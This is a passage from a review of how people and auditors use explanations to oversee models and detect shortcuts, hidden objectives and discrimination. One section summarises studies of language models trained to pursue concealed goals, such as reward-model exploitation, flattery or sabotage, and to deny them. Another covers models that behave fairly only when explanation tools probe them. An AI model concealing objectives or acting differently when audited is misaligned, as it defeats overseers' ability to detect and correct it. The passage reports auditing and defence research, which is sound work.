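Gaube and colleagues propose designing oversight deliberately and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three standards. The lowest is that a person can take over when the system fails, the next is that the person detects and corrects its errors, and the highest is that the person and the system together do better than either alone. Oversight that falls short of the highest standard may still be worth having.

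They also offer a template for organisations to record who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they filled it in for a hiring system with two overseers, they found that each might leave a problem to the other. That finding is useful, but they tried the template on only four example uses and did not measure whether it reduced harm. They agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they say explanations have limited effectiveness.

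The two sides largely agree that oversight should be tested. Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before adopting it, and to submit the plan to public review. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act wrongly presumes that oversight will work, and that each high-risk use needs a test of whether people can follow good advice and correct bad advice. They still disagree, mostly about who must prove what. Green would treat oversight as ineffective until someone shows otherwise, whereas a rule that simply requires an overseer presumes that oversight works.

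A bank could run such a test by planting known errors among the scores and counting how many the officer catches, but the rarity of errors is a problem here too. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true hit rate could be from about 44% to 97%, a range that narrows to about 71% to 87% if she catches 80 out of 100. If one score in 100 is wrong, she would have to review about 10,000 scores to come across 100 errors naturally. Planting errors more densely would speed up the test, but it might also make her more watchful than usual.

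Some faults are also almost impossible to spot in a single case. A high likelihood of pneumonia is plausible for any one 85-year-old with respiratory failure, and becomes suspicious only when the model gives the same answer for nearly all such patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a second layer of oversight, in which developers monitor a system's outputs over many cases and can retrain or redesign it.

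## Can developers and auditors find a model's faults with explanations?

Developers can spend days looking for a fault that a loan officer would have to notice in minutes, and they can retrain the model once they find it. Many already use explanations to look for faults. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 53% had wanted to debug a model, compared with 59% who had wanted to increase trust.

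Developers and auditors often look for a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's data but not in the real world. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Measuring accuracy is a poor way to find such a fault, because test images from the same hospitals usually contain the same cue.

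### Wolves in the snow

The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), which introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of the image that led to each answer, and answered the same questions again.

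| Students (out of 27) who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The experiment lacked two comparisons. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, especially since people can take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. No one judged a sound classifier either, so the explanations might have lowered trust in a good one too. The fault was also easy to recognise, because snow is visible and has a name, and 12 students had thought of it without help.

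Another experiment in the same paper is closer to what developers do. A classifier sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, partly by using authors' names and message headers. It was right 94% of the time on messages from the same collection, but only 57% of the time on websites about the two subjects. The researchers trained a second version on data without many of these cues, and it scored 89% on the messages and 69% on the websites. A developer who tested both versions only on the original collection would have chosen the first, which did worse on the websites. Online workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the second.

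Other workers, none of them experts in machine learning, marked words that the first classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each of the three rounds used different workers and took an average of 3.6 minutes, so just under 11 minutes of work produced a classifier that did much better on the websites. Nobody did the same job without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. But it does show people acting successfully on the explanations they saw, probably because anyone who knows a little about religion can tell that an author's name is irrelevant.

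### Shortcuts in medical images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported AI systems that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way to find out what such systems learn. The images of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, while those of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the disease.

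The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. The drop showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the fault. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the markers that indicate the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, and the images' edges. The researchers then trained a generative model to make uninfected X-rays look infected and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but it often added or removed the side markers too.

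The researchers edited the X-rays to check these leads. Swapping the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images changed the model's predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image made the model more likely to predict COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models until someone has examined them with explainable AI, because testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works in the new hospital. For example, if more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising a patient's sex. In their own study, however, the drop in performance revealed the problem, the explanations narrowed the search for a cause, and the edited images confirmed the cause. The researchers also had some idea what to look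 for, since an earlier study had found that models could detect pneumonia from text on X-rays.

Saliency maps are poor at finding shortcuts that affect a whole image, such as its colour balance, because there is no particular area to highlight. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) instead used counterfactual images to audit five AI systems that detect skin cancer. For each system, a generative model altered photographs of moles and similar marks to produce pairs of images, one that the system rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images and recorded how each pair differed, without knowing which image the system had rated as malignant.

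All five systems relied on how dark the mark was, as dermatologists do. But the dermatologists also found cues of doubtful medical value, including the texture of the surrounding skin, hair and a pink tint. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes a co-author, Roxana Daneshjou, who suggests that one system's training data may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some results from ordinary photographs, but in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying device, hair usually made the systems more likely to classify the mark as benign.

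The researchers confirmed the effect of the tint by changing the colour of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made one system more likely to classify an image as malignant and another less likely, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The researchers couldn't test most of the other cues this way because no reliable method existed for changing only, say, a mole's pigment pattern. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method from Google, which also combines generated images with review by experts from several disciplines.

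Developers can sometimes find a shortcut without explaining a model at all. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one named cue, such as an image's sharpness. If the sharpness classifier can tell infected from uninfected patients, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. In four collections of COVID-19 X-rays, this method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in the one that computer scientists had assembled and none in the three that medical professionals had assembled. The method can only find shortcuts based on cues that someone has thought to test.

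### Faults planted on purpose

Published discoveries don't show how often explanations fail to reveal a fault. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds:

- a shortcut, with every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest,
- wrong labels on 10% of the training images,
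- weights reset to random values, as in the scrambling test described earlier, and
- images of a kind the model had not trained on.

The background was such an effective shortcut that the model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. Feature attributions highlighted the background, but they were much less useful for finding wrong labels, because an image's attributions looked similar whether the model had trained on it with the right or wrong label.

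The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's answers and one of three kinds of attribution, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Model | Median rating with each kind of attribution |
|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

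Testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its answers were wrong. When a model relied on a shortcut, most said the attributions did not highlight what they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model.

These testers could recognise dogs. The researchers doubt that people would rely so heavily on a model's answers in a task where they couldn't judge those answers themselves.

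### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2022 that this makes the task much easier, because developers usually have to choose what to examine. Suppose a model that estimates a child's stage of growth from X-rays of the hand has learned that a hospital's tag means "before puberty". There are several ways a developer might look for this fault:

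- A saliency map can highlight the tag only if the developer picks an image that has one.
- A concept test measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the developer has defined with example images, so someone must think of collecting images with tags.
- A method that finds the most influential training images will return tagged ones only if the developer starts from a tagged image, and she must then notice what they have in common.

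The researchers planted three shortcuts: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images without it and counted how often the model switched to the linked answer. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% for every shortcut.

When the researchers chose images with the tag, saliency maps of the faulty model highlighted it. But maps of the sound model often highlighted the tag too, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the model used it as a shortcut. The concept test gave fewer false alarms. Neither method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

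In the user study, 200 people judged whether to recommend a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other to find them. The table shows median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
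|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told, no explanation led to a clear rejection of the faulty model. Saliency maps and concept tests lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 but left the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have raised some doubt. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they didn't help people tell the models apart. Among people who had been told, only those given the concept test rejected the faulty model.

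However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unsuspected shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective. Even if a faulty model's explanations differ from a sound model's, a developer who has only the faulty model must recognise its explanations as strange with nothing to compare them to.

### Hidden objectives in language models

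Auditors of language models look for a broader range of faults, including goals that a model conceals. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

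Three of the four teams found the objective. These three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included searching the data, writing prompts to expose the behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders to pick out features of the internal activity. Because these teams had both kinds of access, their success doesn't show how much interpretability added.

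In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically, using an AI agent instead of human teams. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

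| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | about 35% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model the start of a document to continue, which can reveal information it has learned not to output in a chat. The technique helped only when a second model supplied a wide variety of prompts.

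Tools that examine or alter a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, though some helped with easier targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations, and often made results worse after the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

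A tool could also uncover good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or guessed wrong despite having the right evidence. The clinicians who saw heatmaps of biased predictions may have had a similar problem.

These results may underestimate what interpretability can do for a skilled auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model, and each investigation was short. The successful human teams could also search the training data, but the agent couldn't, so the experiment doesn't compare interpretability with data search.

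Auditors also can't easily tell what they have missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this and the amount of researchers' time audits take as major challenges in auditing new models. Anthropic has tested its own audits by planting faults in three models, which it trained to sabotage the company by, for example, deleting data.

### Why experts might gain more

A developer can test what an explanation suggests before relying on it. For example, explanations might suggest 20 possible shortcuts in a lender's model, 19 of them false. If each takes ten minutes to test by editing some applications, the developer can test all 20 in just over three hours and find one fault that might affect thousands of decisions. A loan officer whose explanations were wrong that often would do better to ignore them. The developer can also look for applications that might expose a fault,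 while the officer has to judge whichever ones arrive.

Both medical audits fit this account, since researchers compared many images and then checked at least one suspicion by changing the images directly. The 2022 user study provides more controlled evidence because it varied whether people started with a suspicion. Telling people about possible shortcuts led them to reject the faulty model when they had a concept test, but not when they had no explanation. People may therefore be better at finding faults when they have both a suspicion and a suitable tool than when they have only one.

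But that evidence is thin. Suspecting a fault didn't help people who saw saliency maps, and people who had been told about shortcuts but saw no explanations rated the faulty model above the sound one, which suggests that the medians are noisy. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough either, since about half of the participants had trained a model. The medical audits are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish an audit that finds a shortcut than one in which the explanations revealed nothing.

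None of these studies compared experts who had explanations with experts who didn't, while giving both groups the same faulty model, the same data and several days to work. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how many of the faults the experts would have found without explanations, by searching the data and testing the model on unusual cases.

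## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

Developers often don't know what kind of shortcut they are looking for, but discrimination ought to be easier to find because the law lists the attributes that must not count against people. According to *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022), regulations justify adverse action notices, which give consumers the reasons for an unfavourable credit decision, as a way to prevent discrimination. But an explanation can only show which inputs a model uses, and a model can disadvantage a group without having the protected attribute as an input.

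### What counts as discrimination

A model discriminates directly if the protected attribute itself changes the output, for example when a formula takes points off women's scores. A model without this attribute can still treat groups unequally through a proxy. Besides postcodes, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) mentions length of credit history as a proxy for age and university as a proxy for gender, since some colleges are for women. The study found that explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy.

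Researchers also distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people, from group fairness, which compares results between groups. Demographic parity, a common measure of group fairness, requires the same share of each group to get the favourable result. Equalized odds, another measure, requires equal error rates, so a lender would have to refuse the same share of reliable borrowers in each group and approve the same share of unreliable ones. These measures can conflict when one group repays more often than another. A lender that approved only the borrowers who would repay, and all of them, would then satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity.

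None of these measures is enough to determine whether a lender has broken the law. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason, and they doubt that anyone can reduce the search for such a reason to a formula. EU law prohibits discrimination by private companies only in certain areas, such as employment, and only for certain attributes. It covers ethnic origin, for example, but generally not local origin or financial situation, and a postcode may indicate all three.

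### A gap that one explanation doesn't show

The lender from earlier scores applicants as 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + 1 × postcode grade, and requires a score of at least 7.5. Suppose its applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Both groups have an average income band of 3 and average half a missed payment, but the average postcode grade is 4 in group A and 2 in group B.

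| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Applicants approved | 69% | 31% |
| Average attribution to income band | 0 | 0 |
| Average attribution to missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Average attribution to postcode grade | +1 | −1 |

Ethnicity is not an input, so it receives no attribution. A refused applicant from group B sees −1 beside her postcode, and so does anyone from group A in a grade 2 postcode. Neither can tell from this that the lender approves group A more than twice as often as group B.

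The approval rates show the gap, and an auditor can calculate them from the decisions and each applicant's group, without an explanation. The attributions then help to locate the source, since the postcode accounts for the whole 2-point difference in mean scores. Without the postcode, both groups would average 4.5.

Finding the source doesn't show whether the lender can justify using it. If people in grade 2 postcodes default more often than others with the same income and payment record, the lender has an argument for using the grade. That argument is much weaker if the grade only reflects earlier lenders' reluctance to do business there. The attributions are the same in both cases.

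### Seven claims from 175 papers

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers published since 2016 and sorts their statements about explanations and fairness into seven typical claims. The table pairs each claim with its main caveat.

| What explanations are supposed to do | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can fully understand a model that is unfair |
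| Let people report whether a model is fair | A model can disadvantage a group without using the protected attribute |
| Let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of fairness and on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated |
| Let people reduce unfairness | Removing the protected attribute leaves its proxies and can make results worse for a minority |
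| Help people judge a model's fairness | Whoever provides the explanation can choose a misleading one |
| Make people see a model as fairer | This is desirable only if the model is fair |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods show whether a model uses a protected attribute, which is a poor guide to whether its results are fair |

Some of the papers took a low attribution for the protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. The lender's formula would pass this test despite a gap of 38 percentage points between groups.

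The same test can also fail a model that has no gap. Suppose the lender adds 2 points to the score of everyone in group B. Both groups now average 8.5 and the lender approves 69% of each, but ethnicity has a large attribution. The new formula satisfies demographic parity but violates any standard of individual fairness that forbids the use of ethnicity, because two applicants with identical figures can receive scores 2 points apart. An attribution can show that the formula uses ethnicity, but people have to decide which standard applies.

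Deck and colleagues argue that using a protected attribute can sometimes make a model fairer. Students who can afford coaching and resits may get higher marks on an admissions test than equally able students who can't. If that advantage is more common in one group, the same mark predicts different university results for each group, and a model that uses group membership can adjust for this. A developer who sees the attribute in an explanation and removes it may end up with a model that fits the majority better than the minority.

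Explanations can also reveal that refused applicants in one group have to change more than those in another to be approved, a kind of unfairness that approval rates don't measure. An applicant with no missed payments needs income band 2 if she lives in a grade 4 postcode, but band 3 in a grade 2 postcode. Counterfactual explanations collected from many applicants and sorted by group would show that refused applicants in group B usually have to change more. Deck and colleagues caution that dishonest companies can manipulate such explanations to hide the difference.

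They advise anyone who claims that explanations improve fairness to specify the kind of explanation, the kind of fairness, how the explanation improves it, and who benefits.

### How an unfair model can have innocent explanations

An easy way to mislead people is to choose which true explanation to give them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan if she had belonged to that group, which would give her grounds to complain. Instead, it tells her that she would have received it with twice her income, which can also be true but hides the discrimination.

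A company can also choose a flattering summary of the whole model, like the misleading rules in the bail experiment. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. The researchers searched for rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but showed a gap between groups at most half as large as the model's.

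| Task | Gap in the model | Gap in the rules | Decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income (women and men) | 13 points | 6 points | 91% |
| Predicting reoffending (Black and white defendants) | 17 points | 8 points | 75% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the income model, but the least important input to the rules. The researchers also explained single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model rejected, they found rules that gave the same answer as the model and had no gap between men and women with similar details.

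The loan example shows how a summary can match a model so well and still hide discrimination. Of 100 applicants from each group, the lender approves 69 in group A and 31 in group B. Suppose a summary gets every decision right except that it counts 19 of the refused applicants in group B as approved. It matches the lender's decisions in 181 of 200 cases, or about 91%, yet it halves the gap from 38 percentage points to 19. The gap shrinks this much because all the summary's errors concern the group that the lender disadvantages.

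A third kind of deception involves the model itself. Biewer and colleagues recall the diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned off exhaust cleaning at other times. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can evade explanation methods in a similar way. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered versions of a person's details, many of which look unlike any real person's. A model that can tell the altered details from real ones can discriminate in practice but give unbiased results when either method tests it.

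Slack and colleagues built models whose decisions depended only on race or gender for real cases, but on an unrelated input for artificial ones. The table gives the share of cases in which the explanation ranked the unrelated input as the most important.

| Task | What really decided | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating defendants' risk | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Predicting violent crime in communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
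| Rating loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. When the models used two unrelated inputs instead of one, they hid the role of race from SHAP in only about 70% of cases. The models designed to fool SHAP made the intended discriminatory decision in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the discrimination also reduced it. The study tested only explanation methods that alter the inputs, and others may not have this weakness. The discrimination was so extreme that a table of outcomes by group would have exposed it.

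### Whether an auditor could tell

Researchers have made some progress in detecting these deceptions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack and tested whether measures of explanation quality could identify the correct explanation, the one that names the protected attribute. One measure, AXE, always gave that explanation the best score, but it was tested against only this one known attack.

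Another check is to compare how well a summary matches the model's decisions in each group. In the loan example, the misleading summary matches all 100 decisions about group A but only 81 of those about group B. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a large difference can suggest fairwashing but doesn't prove it, because any imperfect summary will match some groups better than others. It also notes that, in general, nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

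*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading summaries also worked for people whose cases were not used to create them, and could carry over from one model to another. The paper proposes measuring how much room there is for deception, rather than trying to catch a particular one, by calculating the range of unfairness among all summaries that closely match a model. If close matches to a lender's model had gaps of anywhere from 5 to 40 points, a summary with a gap of 5 would prove very little about the model's fairness.

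An auditor faces a more basic problem if all the evidence comes from the company. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) describe a company that gives auditors access to a fair model but uses a discriminatory one with its customers. They argue that an auditor with only one source can't detect this, and propose comparing that source with an independent one, which can be useful even if the two don't correspond exactly. For a lender, the independent source might be decisions reported by customers. Approval rates, too, are only as reliable as the records used to calculate them.

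### Worse explanations for some groups

Even an explanation that isn't meant to mislead can give a false picture of a model's fairness if it is less accurate for one group than another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models that predicted whether people would have a high income, pass the US bar exam, die in intensive care or reoffend. It used four explanation methods, each of which imitates a model with a simpler one, and measured how often the simpler model gave the same answer as the original.

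The results varied widely by task. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions about the bar exam, it matched the network 21 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. For income, the match rates for men and women differed by about 21 points. For the other two tasks, the groups differed by only 1 to 2 points. In the income data, the worst explanations seem to have gone to men, even though they were the larger group.

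SHAP matched the models equally well for every group when it used all the inputs, but it matched them better for some groups than others when it used fewer. Designers often prefer fewer inputs because short explanations are easier to read.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how such differences distort an auditor's view of a model. If the error is the summary's approval rate minus the model's, then

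gap in the model − gap in the summary = error for group B − error for group A

The misleading summary of the lender's decisions is exactly right for group A but overstates approvals in group B by 19 points, so it understates the gap between the groups by the same amount. These errors would mislead an auditor just as much if a method made them by accident. A summary distorts the gap when its errors favour one group. One that wrongly approved and wrongly refused equal numbers in group B would match the model less well for that group but leave the gap unchanged.

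The researchers tried to correct the problem by giving more weight to cases where the explanations were wrong. This reduced LIME's differences between groups for the neural networks on three of the four tasks, though not to zero. Balancing the size of the groups in the data used to build decision-tree explanations mostly didn't help. Making the original models fairer reduced the differences in most cases but did not remove them.

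In a simulation, larger differences in explanation quality between groups led to larger differences in how accurately decision-makers judged each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that besides equal explanation quality, fairness requires every group to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them. For example, an accurate list of attributions is of little use to an applicant who can't read the language it is written in.

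### Comparing applicants with invented ones

Biewer and colleagues propose a monitor that looks for unfair treatment of individuals while a system is in use. It builds on a rule that Dwork and colleagues suggested in 2012, known as the Lipschitz condition:

difference between two outputs ≤ L × difference between the two inputs

L is a constant that someone chooses in advance. The rule permits large differences in people's scores only if the people themselves differ a lot, so whether a model satisfies it depends heavily on how one measures the difference between people.

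Take two loan applicants who are identical except that one lives in a grade 4 postcode and the other in a grade 2 postcode. Their scores differ by 2. Suppose L is 3.

| How much one postcode grade counts | Difference between the applicants | Largest permitted difference in scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as much as an income band) | 2 | 6 | Fair |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Unfair |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Unfair |

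The lender's formula is the same in every row. People will find it fair if they count the postcode as a legitimate sign of risk, and unfair if they exclude it as a mere proxy for ethnicity. The rule can't show whether using the postcode is justified, but applying it requires people to state their view openly. Biewer and colleagues say there is no standard choice of measure and that finding suitable ones is still an open problem.

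They also consider a single constant L too rigid. In their invented hiring system, lowering a candidate's skill mark from 0.20 to 0.19 puts him below a minimum and cuts his overall score from 0.53 to 0.50. They consider this small jump fair, but permitting it requires an L of at least 6.7. The same L would also permit a system in which lowering his skill mark from 0.20 to 0.13 cut his score from 0.67 to 0.49. They therefore replace L with a function that allows steep changes only between nearly identical people.

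The monitor then works as follows:

1. It takes an applicant's details and score.
2. It invents applicants with other details and has the system score them.
3. It searches for the invented applicant whose score differs most from the real one's, relative to what the function permits.
4. If the difference exceeds the limit, it shows the overseer both applicants.

A monitor that compared applicants only with each other could not expose unfair treatment unless someone suitable for comparison happened to apply.

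In Biewer and colleagues' main example, a university employee, Unica, oversees a system that scores 4,096 applicants for a PhD programme from their university's rank, their grades and a test result. The monitor flags three applicants. One, Alexa, scores low enough to be rejected. Her invented counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers, yet scores much higher. Unica investigates and learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. Another applicant, John, scores much higher than his counterpart, and Unica concludes that the system has overrated him.

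The comparison gave Unica a reason to investigate, but she had to discover the connection with race herself because race wasn't one of the system's inputs. Biewer and colleagues call this invented case a toy example, and they had not yet tested the monitor with real decision-makers.

The monitor would miss the lender's discrimination if each postcode grade counted as much as an income band. The formula's value would then never exceed the limit, so the monitor would flag nobody, although the lender refuses 69% of group B. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect group unfairness. They suggest recording the monitor's results and checking whether it flags some groups more often, but that check wouldn't reveal the discrimination here because neither group would be flagged.

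*Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (2022) presents a different method, which searches the data for the group that a model discriminates against most and describes that group by a few key attributes. The search could find a disadvantaged group that nobody had thought to compare, such as young women in certain postcodes.

A system that is never flagged can still be unfair, because the monitor may run out of time before it finds a suitable comparison. A system designed to hide discrimination might also detect the invented applicants and score them without bias, as Slack and colleagues' models did with artificial cases.

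The monitor's findings could help in court. A person who claims discrimination under EU law normally has to prove the facts, which is very hard when the decision came from complex software. Biewer and colleagues cite EU Court of Justice rulings that shift the burden of proof if someone who appears to have suffered discrimination would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the law. They argue that the monitor's findings could supply the initial evidence of discrimination. The company would then have to show it had a good reason for the difference.

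## Do people who see explanations notice discrimination and decide more fairly?

Unica, the fictional university employee in Biewer and colleagues' example, saw a suspicious comparison, investigated it and found a connection with race. Researchers who test explanations on real people have to separate three things that her story combines: judging that a model is unfair, identifying what is unfair about it, and making fairer decisions with its help.

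A loan officer could call a score unfair, notice discrimination, or narrow the gap between two ethnic groups without doing the other two. She might call a score unfair because she distrusts computers. She might know that the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity and still refuse the applicant because the score is low. Or she might overrule so many scores at random that the gap narrows without her noticing any discrimination.

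### Judging a model unfair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge a model that used five facts about each criminal defendant, including race, to predict whether the defendant would reoffend. One version, trained on raw court data, counted being African American against a defendant. The researchers trained another version on data altered to reduce this bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to nearly zero (−0.036).

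The raw model would have changed its prediction for 23 defendants if their race had been different. Each worker reviewed predictions for six defendants, two of them drawn from this group, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Weights | How strongly each fact counted towards the prediction, in plus and minus signs |
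| Group percentages | How often past defendants who shared each fact had the predicted outcome |
| Counterfactual | Which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction |
| Similar cases | How often past defendants with identical details had the predicted outcome |

Workers rated the raw model as less fair than the altered one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than those that did not. Counterfactual explanations made the race-dependent predictions easiest to spot, probably because they stated that the result would have been different had the defendant been of another race. Someone who saw only the weights had to work out that the defendant was close enough to the threshold for race to change the outcome.

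However, counterfactuals had this effect only on workers who thought it unfair to use race. A third of the workers considered it fair or had no view, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair than the altered one. The advantage of counterfactuals became statistically significant only when Dodge and colleagues accounted for these attitudes, so it needs confirming. Every worker saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four kinds was better than none.

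Explanations that cited similar cases tended to get the lowest fairness ratings, but not because they exposed discrimination. One worker objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, little more than half of whom had reoffended. That is a reasonable complaint about weak evidence, but it would apply to a defendant of any race, so a low rating doesn't show that someone has noticed discrimination.

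People also disagree about when a difference between groups is unfair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary cancer test for two races. They varied what people knew about the background to a difference, but did not test explanations. In one scenario, a model trained only on one race was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on the other was right 78% of the time. Given figures like these, people tended to think a combined model was fairer if it kept the difference than if it was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models were equally accurate, or people weren't told how accurate they were, they preferred equal accuracy.

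Tong and colleagues conclude that people judge a difference partly by what they think caused it. If so, an explanation could make a model seem fairer just by suggesting an innocent cause for the difference, without helping the people the model disadvantages.

In his dissertation, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, Schöffer (2023) found that people rated a system as fairer the more they were told about it, and warned that dishonest designers could exploit this. But in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) reports that in earlier studies of biased systems, explanations sometimes raised trust because the system seemed open and sometimes lowered it because the system seemed biased.

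### Naming what is unfair

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is an extreme test of how information affects people. The researchers built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its predictions were correct for 93.7% of the candidates in their data. Because most candidates pass, predicting a pass for everyone would have been correct for 94.8%.

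Each of 83 online participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass. The researchers varied how much else was on the screen:

- 28 people saw the candidate's details, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
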